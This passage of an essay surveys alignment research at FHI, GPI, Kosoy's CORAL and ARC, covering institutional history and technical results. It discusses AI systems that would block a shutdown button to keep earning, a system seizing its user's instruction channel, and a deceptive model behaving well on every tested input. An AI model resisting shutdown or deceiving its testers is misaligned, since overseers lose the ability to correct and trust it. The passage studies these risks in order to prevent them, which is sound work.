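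Another FHI result, from a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, concerned whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. If a woman loses a game of chess, she may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and an observer can't tell which from her moves alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The machine also needs assumptions about how people fail to be rational.

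FHI also employed Eric Drexler, an engineer who argued in 2019 that advanced AI need not take the form of an agent with goals, the kind of system most alignment theorists were studying. When AI practitioners doubted that safety research was real science, FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences, so they were less insular than their freedom might suggest.

FHI's mix of disciplines made hiring difficult in a philosophy faculty. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines, or to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. MIRI could hire such people directly.

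### The freeze and the closure

The university employed the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and grants to the institute needed the university's acceptance. In 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, part of what the institute's closing statement called "increasing administrative headwinds". FHI could no longer use donations it had already received to hire new researchers. It never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Sandberg attributes this both to the freeze and to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments.

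Dismissing people at Oxford was practically impossible, so FHI had offered contracts of two or three years, which allowed it to take a chance on unusual candidates. Only about 30 per cent of these hires were later offered an extension. Once FHI could not replace those who left, expiring contracts steadily reduced its staff without the faculty having to dismiss anyone. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. According to Ough, by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size, even though the faculty relaxed the hiring freeze from time to time. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

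Senior staff discussed possible solutions: appointing a chief executive to work alongside Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. In public, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that FHI had made an important contribution, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work.

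In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him the email played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have caused it.

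### The faculty's case

Former staff mostly blame bureaucracy. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, they counted 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered money to expand it, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

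But the faculty had reasonable concerns. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The university was legally responsible for all FHI staff, although their salaries depended on outside grants. New staff had to fit into Oxford's pay structure, however rich the donor was. An exemption for one wealthy institute would have been hard to justify to the university's other employees.

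FHI could also be difficult to work with. Its staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty paid for a phone contract that FHI had forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". By his account, a monthly meeting with the faculty's head of administration had once solved most problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who designed FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and argued in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg agrees that FHI did not invest enough in those relations.

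The two sides also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because some of FHI's policy proposals looked more like activism than research. Another replied that social scientists make policy proposals all the time.

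### Permanent posts and temporary institutes

FHI's experience suggests that universities protect people with permanent posts much better than they protect institutes. Britain ended American-style tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s, but a permanent academic post at Oxford is still very secure. There is no sign that anyone at Oxford ordered an FHI researcher to abandon a question, but the faculty controlled appointments, and that was enough to end the institute.

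MIRI closed its agent foundations team because its leaders had lost faith in the research, but Bostrom still believed in FHI's work and had money to pay for it. An independent nonprofit can at least spend what its donors give it, whereas an institute in a university also needs the support of its host.

The safest arrangement may be to work at an institute while holding a permanent post elsewhere. Eva Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto to become director of GPI. This gave her a job to return to if GPI closed, whereas a researcher employed only by GPI would have had to find a new one.

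### GPI's reliance on journals

GPI studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics, and wanted other academics to take up its questions. Its researchers and affiliates published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and in the *American Economic Review*. It hosted 20 academic workshops and helped young economists get places at universities such as Stanford and MIT.

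This approach brought in some useful criticism. David Thorstad of GPI published "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" in *Philosophical Studies*, disputing the idea that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. He also wrote a working paper on the limits of theorems meant to show that AI systems will seek power. An organisation whose donors and staff all accepted the arguments he criticised might have found it harder to employ him.

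The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had the same host as FHI and seems to have got on with it better. Ough calls GPI "more academically legible" and cites it as a comparable organisation that survived the faculty's bureaucracy. But despite its long list of journal articles, GPI outlived FHI by only about 15 months. It announced that it had closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason. The cause could have been money, the faculty or a decision by GPI's own leaders.

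### Thornley's shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at GPI, took up the question that Armstrong and the MIRI researchers had worked on: how to design an AI system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, never tries to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In "The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists" (2024), Thornley proved three theorems about why this is difficult.

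Two standard conditions on a system's preferences matter most here. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. They are transitive if, roughly, they fit into a consistent order. For example, if the system likes A as much as B and prefers C to B, it must also prefer C to A.

Suppose an AI system running a business could be shut down early, or keep running and earn either $5 or $6. Any useful system prefers earning $6 to earning $5. If it is indifferent between being shut down and earning $5, it must therefore prefer earning $6 to being shut down. It can be indifferent between this shutdown and at most one level of earnings. At every other level, it has a preference about whether the shutdown happens.

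Thornley's first theorem is that a system that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. This assumes, roughly, that the system doesn't object to the act of interfering with the button. The second theorem is that a system that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that a system that cares enough about the future will often accept losses now to influence the button later.

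His solution is to give up completeness. People often have no preference between two quite different careers, and a slightly higher salary in one doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, an AI system could prefer earning $6 to earning $5 when the shutdown time is the same, but have no preference between any two outcomes in which it is shut down at different times. In a 2025 working paper, Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such a system ignores how its actions affect the chance of an early shutdown.

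To see how this would change the system's behaviour, suppose blocking the button costs $1 and raises the system's chance of continuing to run from 50 to 90 per cent.

| Action | Earnings if it shuts down early | Earnings if it runs on | Chance of running on | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $3 | $10 | 50% | $6.50 |
| Block the button | $2 | $9 | 90% | $8.30 |

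A system that maximises expected earnings blocks the button. Thornley's system compares the two actions separately for each length of time. Leaving the button alone is $1 better in both cases, so the system does that whatever the probabilities are. The argument works only if blocking the button uses some resource, but it will usually take at least a little time or energy.

One objection is that other agents could exploit a system with incomplete preferences. In the business example, the system might swap C for A and then A for B, and end up $1 worse off. Thornley replies that the system can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Adam Bales, who was also at GPI but working on a different question, had given Thornley some support in 2023 by arguing in *Philosophical Studies* that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI will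 behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

It is much less clear whether anyone can train a powerful system to have these preferences. Thornley and four co-authors tested a training method on simulated agents that collected coins on a grid. The agents got less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, and they learned to collect coins effectively while varying how long they ran. This is encouraging, but the agents were far simpler than a modern language model.

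### What the journal published

GPI lists four papers by Thornley on shutdown. One, which presents the problem and theorems about it, appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and another appeared at the Technical AI Safety Conference. The other two, which develop his full proposal for solving the problem, were still working papers when GPI closed.

This division makes sense because decision theorists have argued about completeness and transitivity for decades, so they could judge Thornley's theorems by the standards of their own field, as logicians could judge Critch's. Referees would have had more trouble assessing a proposal that depends on what training will produce.

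Journals normally keep referee reports confidential, so it is harder to tell what the referees changed. The format at least pushed Thornley to state his assumptions precisely. A donor who read only the journal article would learn why the problem is hard, but would need GPI's working papers to learn much about whether his solution works.

### Where the people and questions went

Many of FHI's researchers stayed in the field. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Toby Ord, another senior researcher, moved to the Oxford Martin School, so some of FHI's work continued elsewhere in the university. The AI governance team has done well as an independent organisation.

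Philosophers elsewhere are also working on shutdown. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down. People would let it reach that goal only after it did something useful, and if it became dangerous, it would probably just shut itself down. Thornley wants to avoid systems that try to cause their own shutdown, so the two proposals conflict.

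Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who wrote a survey of arguments for catastrophic AI risk with Bales and another philosopher, also works in an ordinary department, at Rutgers University–Newark. Philosophers like him and Goldstein don't depend on an institute's survival.

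## The learning-theoretic agenda: from a grant to its own organisation

Vanessa Kosoy's programme, like Thornley's work on shutdown, has appeared partly in journals and partly in informal venues, but over more years and across several organisations. Learning theorists have accepted some of its mathematics, but the alignment method Kosoy wants that mathematics to support has appeared mostly on online forums.

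### From spare time to CORAL

Kosoy took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then chose the software industry over academia. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she says she worked mostly in computer vision, including at her own start-up, before some papers on the mathematics of general intelligence led her to AI safety. She did research in her free time and posted it on LessWrong. MIRI invited her to workshops and later began to pay her. A charitable grant from the Long-Term Future Fund then let her work full time.

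She gives personal reasons for starting outside a department, calling herself an autodidact and saying she preferred a career in industry. She does not argue in the interview that a university would have been a bad place for this research, and she later enrolled at two.

In 2022 David Manheim launched the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity, and Kosoy joined its board. According to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, ALTER received $320,000 from the Future Fund and returned most of it. The fund's money came from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Lightspeed Grants gave ALTER $316,900 specifically for the learning-theoretic work. By the end of 2023, ALTER reported that this work ran largely through an affiliate with its own fiscal sponsor.

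Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which has a Delaware address and existed by June 2025. Her *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for donations, lists two team members, Kosoy and Alexander Appel. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government funder), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. The last two paid Kosoy directly.

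Kosoy also wrote a master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a well-known learning theorist. On her forum profile, she says that she is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and that her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same".

A doctoral student rarely runs a laboratory with its own donors. The arrangement gives her academic supervision without making the programme depend on a department's approval. Having other funders also protected her when MIRI gave up on agent foundations in 2024. But maintaining five sources of money for two people must take a lot of time.

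### Regret

Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, which is the gap between the reward it could expect if it knew how its environment worked and the reward it actually gets. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the agent pulls one of several levers, or "arms", and each arm pays a random reward from its own fixed distribution. If the best arm pays E* on average, then after N rounds:

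**Regret = N × E* − expected total reward**

One standard algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. The agent does well if that estimate is right, and if it is too high, the agent finds out and lowers it. For K arms with rewards between −1 and 1, the thesis quotes a proof that this algorithm's regret is at most 8√(KN ln N) + 3K after N rounds. With two arms, this bound is about 3,440 after 10,000 rounds and 42,000 after a million, so the bound on average regret per round falls from about 0.34 to about 0.04. No algorithm can do much better in general, because every algorithm has a regret of at least √(KN)/10 in some environment.

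A discipline can easily absorb results of this type, because referees can compare each bound with earlier ones and ask how far it is from the best possible bound.

Most such theorems are difficult to apply to alignment because they assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. An agent in the physical world cannot have such a hypothesis, because the world is far more complex than the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an extreme case, the predictor simulates the agent, so the agent cannot also simulate the predictor.

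### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's theory of how an agent should reason when it can only partly describe its environment. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and picks the action whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.3 and 0.6. She can bet on heads or tails, winning 1 if she is right, or take a sure payment of 0.45.

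| Choice | Value if heads has probability 0.3 | Value if heads has probability 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Bet on tails | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

She takes the sure payment. Someone who gave heads a single probability for both bets would never do this, because one of the bets would then be worth at least 0.5.

In the example, the coin's bias can depend on which bet she makes, as it might if the coin's owner were trying to beat her. If the bias were fixed in advance, she could choose her side by tossing a fair coin of her own, and would win half the time whatever the bias. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers the harder case, in which nature can pick any distribution from the set attached to the agent's action, and can change its pick in response to everything that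 has happened so far.

### What learning theorists accepted

Appel and Kosoy published this paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. The agent begins with a class of hypotheses, each of which attaches a set of distributions to every action. At least one hypothesis must be true, but only in the sense that the actual distribution always lies in the set it attaches to the agent's action. Regret is measured against the best worst-case result available under a true hypothesis, which would be 0.45 a round in the coin example.

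Under this standard, the agent need not stay cautious forever. If heads always has a probability of 0.6, and the agent's class also includes the hypothesis that it does, then both hypotheses are true. An agent with low regret must do well under each of them, so the average reward must approach 0.6.

The main result extends work by Foster and colleagues on ordinary, single-distribution hypotheses. It gives an upper bound on regret that depends on both how hard it is to act well while still learning which hypotheses are true and how well the agent predicts outcomes. Appel and Kosoy make these predictions with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, as in logical induction. Their upper and lower bounds do not meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow an agent to keep its regret below the number of rounds raised to some power less than 1.

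Appel and Kosoy also improved on published regret bounds in two special cases. In one, an agent plays T episodes of H steps each in an environment with S states and A actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the earlier bound was H²∛(SAT²) and the new one is H√(S³AT). If the number of episodes increases a hundredfold, the earlier bound grows by a factor of about 22 and the new one by a factor of 10.

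The improvement may take many episodes to appear. If we also ignore constants, the new bound is smaller only when T is greater than S⁷A/H⁶. With 4 actions and 10 steps, that means more than 40 episodes for 10 states and more than 400 million for 100 states. Appel and Kosoy also say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient and leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

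On LessWrong, Kosoy announced the paper as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". The official title instead uses "robust", already a standard term for this kind of model. The examples in the introduction are a household robot that can predict objects better than it can predict people, a self-driving car and an automated investor. As with Critch's theorem, a referee could judge the paper without being interested in alignment.

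*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) is about a learner that may give several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right answer and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proved that every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups, depending on whether the best achievable limit on mistakes over N rounds is roughly constant, roughly √N, or N itself, which gives no useful guarantee.

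### Predicting sequences

Kosoy's 2026 papers seem even further from alignment. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) looked for fast algorithms for predicting the next symbol in a sequence that have a proven limit on mistakes and become almost perfect on rich families of patterns. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every possible program, has the guarantees, but no computer can run it. Deep learning works very well in practice but lacks strong guarantees.

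Her algorithms achieve a version of all three aims for highly structured sequences. One example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001. Counting positions from zero, a symbol is 1 if its position written in binary has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Position 5 is 101 in binary, so its symbol is 0. A machine with only two internal states can apply this rule. For sequences with such a simple rule, an algorithm in *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) makes a number of mistakes that grows at most with the logarithm of the length, so going from a thousand symbols to a million only doubles the limit.

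*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a predictor that needs much less time and memory but suits a narrower class of sequences. Kosoy leaves open whether this trade-off can be avoided. The introductions to all three papers treat sequence prediction as a classical problem in AI and statistics, and none mentions alignment.

### What stayed on the forums

The main alignment proposal is Physicalist Superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls a "hypothesized alignment protocol". It is meant to make an AI system reliably learn its user's values and act on them. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory that Kosoy set out in three long forum posts in November 2021.

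As Kosoy explained to Petillo, the proposal treats a human as a computation that the universe is running. The AI system would work out which computations are running, which of those are agents, and which agent is its user, using the causal relations between them. It would then infer the user's values from the whole computation, including private thought as well as behaviour. This is supposed to stop the system from seizing control of the channel the user gives instructions through or changing what the user wants.

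The proposal also models people as imperfect learners, which is the kind of assumption about human irrationality that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be necessary. A regret bound cannot show whether this assumption is right, because that depends on how people actually learn.

Kosoy calls the approach semi-formal. A referee in learning theory would have no earlier bound to compare it with and no agreed definition of success. Seven people, including Abram Demski, did read a draft of the 2023 overview, find errors and suggest changes. Several were alignment researchers, so this was closer to review by colleagues than to the outside refereeing of the 2025 paper.

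### Drift or staging

Kosoy had described the need for something like the 2026 papers two years before they appeared, though they may look like work in a different field. She told Petillo that the agenda requires a "frugal universal prior", a way of favouring simple hypotheses that covers many kinds of phenomena and still allows efficient learning. She thought it might exploit the fact that the real world is made of parts. The sequence papers measure simplicity in this way, by the size of the smallest structured description that produces a sequence. Kosoy presents these measures as possible practical substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the sequence.

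This is good evidence of staging. The published results fill gaps that Kosoy had identified for alignment-related reasons, and in her appeal for CORAL she still names Physicalist Superimitation as a candidate application.

There are also some signs of drift. Her profile lists posts up to June 2025, and no title after 2023 refers to the protocol. She also told Petillo that she was turning to how a learning agent decides which features of the world matter, but none of the five papers from 2025 and 2026 is mainly about that. Plans change in any research, but a doctoral student has a reason to prefer problems that will yield a theorem. Each solved problem also suggests another. The second sequence paper left a gap that the third partly filled, and the third ends with an open problem.

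On balance, the split looks more like a sequence of stages, and the demands of publication probably affect which stage comes first. A theorem about the protocol itself, even in a very simple setting, would be much stronger evidence. Without one, an outsider has to trust Kosoy's judgement that the pieces will eventually fit together.

### Finding collaborators

Kosoy has said that the main bottleneck is a shortage of theorists, and she has tried several ways to find them. In April 2022, *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* advertised a remote job for someone who would be free to choose among the agenda's open problems. Kosoy required a record of mathematical research, which rules out most people who have not been through a university. ALTER had filled a post of this kind by June, according to *ALTER Israel* (Manheim, 2022).

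She also advertised for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism, offered a prize with a fast track into research at ALTER, and mentored newcomers through MATS, a short training programme. In early 2025 she asked on LessWrong whether people were interested in a mentorship scheme. She had hoped to bring interns to Israel, but postponed the plan because of the war.

CORAL still had only two researchers when Kosoy sought money to hire a third through Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The risks she listed included not finding anyone suitable and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough. The appeal raised nothing. This shows that money as well as talent limits recruitment at CORAL, but it is weak evidence about what donors think of the agenda, especially since others were paying for the existing team.

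Unlike a professor, Kosoy also cannot attract recruits with funded doctoral places, since she is still a doctoral student herself.

### The distance to real systems

Sceptics doubt that theorems about bandits and simple sequences will ever explain much about the AI systems that companies build. Petillo raised several versions of this doubt with Kosoy, asking why she didn't study the most widely used systems and why anyone should develop a theory before collecting data.

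She replied that the theory could become useful in three ways. Researchers might one day understand deep learning well enough to combine that understanding with a theory of agents. They might use the theory to design new kinds of AI that people understand from the start. Failing both, they could prove that a simple algorithm is safe and build a practical one that resembles it. Kosoy pointed to a precedent in machine learning, where deep Q-learning imitates a simpler method with a proper mathematical theory.

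She argues that a trend in data can break without warning, and that people need a theory to know when to expect a break. She compares AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could dispute its meaning forever.

The case for having a theory is strong, but it doesn't show that this theory will become usable. Relying on an analogy between a proven algorithm and a practical one is also risky in safety work, since the practical system may fail where the two differ. So far, the agenda has produced efficient algorithms for a narrow prediction task, but none for its fairly general account of decision-making. Kosoy acknowledged to Petillo that her work had much less contact with experiments than some other alignment theory. She hoped to set up an experimental group but had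 not yet done so.

The time available also matters. In the interview, given before she finished her thesis in May 2024, Kosoy said AI capable of threatening human survival was probably several decades away, much later than MIRI's leaders expected. She also argued that any delay from regulation would be valuable mainly because it allowed more time to develop theory.

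## ARC: heuristic explanations in a nonprofit

Referees can judge Kosoy's regret bounds by comparing them with earlier ones. ARC's staff don't need journal papers to keep their jobs, and ARC now judges its theory mainly by whether its methods predict a network's behaviour as well as random sampling does.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity long before anyone can prove its value. One common method is to assume that two things are unrelated until somebody finds an argument that links them. ARC calls this the presumption of independence. Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a good example.

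Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If knowing that n is prime told us nothing about n + 2, the chance that both are prime would be:

**(1/13.8)² ≈ 0.0052**

But the two numbers are linked. If n is odd, so is n + 2. Both are therefore odd half the time, whereas two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but n and n + 2 both avoid it only a third of the time, which reduces the estimate by a quarter. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the overall factor to about 1.32:

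**1.32 × 0.0052 ≈ 0.0069**

About 69 in every 10,000 numbers near a million should therefore begin a twin pair. The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many twin primes. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians generally find the argument convincing.

A heuristic explanation of a neural network would similarly treat the network's parts as unrelated, then add the links that matter. ARC assumes that whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong, some structure in the system explains the error, and that a better argument could take that structure into account. This assumption, called the "no-coincidence principle", is also unproven.

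### Predicting outputs without sampling

Suppose a developer has a program that detects catastrophic outputs and wants to know how often a model's outputs would trigger it. In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. A developer who knows the conditions are independent can estimate the three chances separately with about 3 million runs, instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ runs needed if they only count catastrophes.

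Real networks will have much more complicated structure than this. ARC expects an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. A separate algorithm, the estimator, would use the explanation to calculate the answer.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a minimum standard for estimators. Anyone who averages k random runs of a network can expect a squared error of:

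**variance of the output ÷ k**

If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25, and averaging 10,000 runs gives a typical error of 0.005. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same computing time, given a short explanation of the particular network. The explanation could contain the answer itself, so ARC requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network using the same explanation.

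The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never extrapolates from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. The estimator counts those 100 results and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. The reason for ignoring such strong evidence is that a deceptive model might behave well on every input its testers think of. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its estimate for the untested inputs only when given that explanation.

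The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that nobody can explain, and an estimator can do little better than sample on those. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling in every case would easily beat it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Very small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a public collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

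| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Full explanation, much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, with a more or less full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest network in the table in effect multiplies its two inputs by separate weights and compares the results. In the cases that matter, the weights are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake only when the inputs are almost equal. A short geometric calculation then gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

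The 432-parameter network has 16 internal units, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others find the largest number excluding one particular input. ARC used this idea to design its own network, which is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 units have too many connections to interpret this way, and the small errors in ARC's approximations add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

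A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The commenter is keeping the code private, and there is no sign that anyone has checked the claim. Before the commenter gave these details, Christiano replied that no existing method could explain any of the AlgZoo models in ARC's sense.

### What the target replaces

ARC usually rejects a method as soon as someone describes a plausible way it could fail. This eliminates bad ideas with little effort, but it doesn't show how good the remaining ones are. ARC says that before 2025 it had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough.

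An earlier experiment shows why the choice of benchmark matters. ARC tried to estimate the chance of very rare outputs from small language models. In a 2024 overview of its research, it reported that a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat ordinary sampling but lost to methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output. ARC added that such searches fail in some theoretical cases. The team later moved to simpler networks with random weights, as the talk *Low probability estimation* explains.

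Beating sampling is a useful test because ARC's opinion of a method doesn't affect the result. Anyone can generate random networks, run the method and compare its errors with those of sampling using the same amount of compute. ARC can learn within days that an idea has failed, whereas a journal might take a year or more to reply. The test was less helpful to outsiders in 2025, when ARC announced its progress before any of the new results were ready for publication. A paper on random networks followed in 2026.

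The test replaces only part of what a referee does. A referee might know that statisticians solved the same problem decades ago, or ask why anyone should care about random networks. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its researchers have to decide whether a method that matches sampling counts as mechanistic.

### A public contest

In 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders through a contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for programming competitions. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and must estimate its average outputs using a limited number of arithmetic operations and any method they like, including sampling. ARC wanted help because its own methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

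The rules provide a fairly strict check. AIcrowd counts operations, so faster computers give no advantage, and bases the final ranking on networks that contestants have never seen. First prize is $50,000. The networks had 8 layers of 256 units in the warm-up and 32 layers in Phase 1. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, they have 16 layers of 1,024 units in Phase 2, and the deadline is 17 October 2026. There was therefore no final ranking in early October.

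One interim result is encouraging for ARC. *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, reports ranking around tenth with about a quarter of the permitted computation. The entry used a version of cumulant propagation, the technique behind ARC's own results. Cumulant propagation passes averages, variances and more complicated correlations from each layer to the next. These are the contestant's own figures, and the leading entries may use quite different methods.

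The contest has been less good at producing explanations. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, mentions a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. The survey concludes that "score prizes reward silence", whereas a journal would not publish a method that its authors refused to describe.

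ARC had anticipated some of this. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding. The judging considers the score as well as the ideas, according to AIcrowd, but ARC awards these prizes at its own discretion and is less interested in finely tuned constants or opaque AI-written code. So even with a precise score, ARC relies on expert judgement to decide which entries advance the theory.

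### Critics and replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans. With ARC's support, he then published a series of posts on the obstacles he saw. While at ARC he had volunteered to explain the agenda to the public, but he never managed to describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. He blames himself for much of ARC's silence. Still, donors can hardly be expected to assess a programme that one of its own full-time researchers could not confidently explain. Pressure to publish might have made ARC's leaders write the agenda down sooner.

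Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that a network learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually did, and nothing inside the model explains why. A heuristic explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it can't be used to detect a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could allow the first assumption and rule out the second.

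He also worried that an automatic search for explanations could waste computation. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. The search could then use up its computing budget rediscovering gravity before it found anything about deception.

One ARC researcher at first replied that a good theory of explanations would be useful even without solving the problem of learned facts, but after more thought agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem.

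Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026, after his return. He said ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to take facts as given only when they describe the outside world. ARC once thought it might have to accept the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now thinks an estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than playing many games would. The facts ARC takes as given should be as simple as possible, which rules out "this model always behaves well", since that is about as complicated as the model itself.

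On wasted effort, Christiano said that an explanation only has to cover the structure a network acquires in training. Running the estimator for longer can account for the remaining detail.

Christiano described the new answers as bolder and easier to prove wrong, but not necessarily more comforting. They are an improvement because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the behaviour an unexplainable fact. But ARC has not yet tested how it would separate learned facts from computation, and can't test this until it can explain networks in simpler settings. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

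Dmitry Vaintrob, who was not at ARC, criticised the 2024 overview on different grounds. He thought studying independence assumptions was useful but saw little evidence that a whole theory of neural networks should be built on it. He compared ARC's position to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple programs called cellular automata. Vaintrob wanted ARC to start closer to real systems, for example by asking which independence assumptions describe the texture of a cat's fur in an image model.

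Jacob Hilton of ARC called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said such careful outside feedback was very rare. He agreed that ARC had spent too long on an overly specific version of its idea. He defended a mathematical approach by arguing that attempts to interpret networks in human terms had seldom beaten simple methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that Darwin's theory would have failed the same test for a long time.

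This exchange was as useful as a good referee's report, but it happened only because Vaintrob chose to write a long comment. ARC has since made its claims easier to test. It has not really followed Vaintrob's advice to start from realistic systems, since its best results are still about random networks.

### Christiano's return

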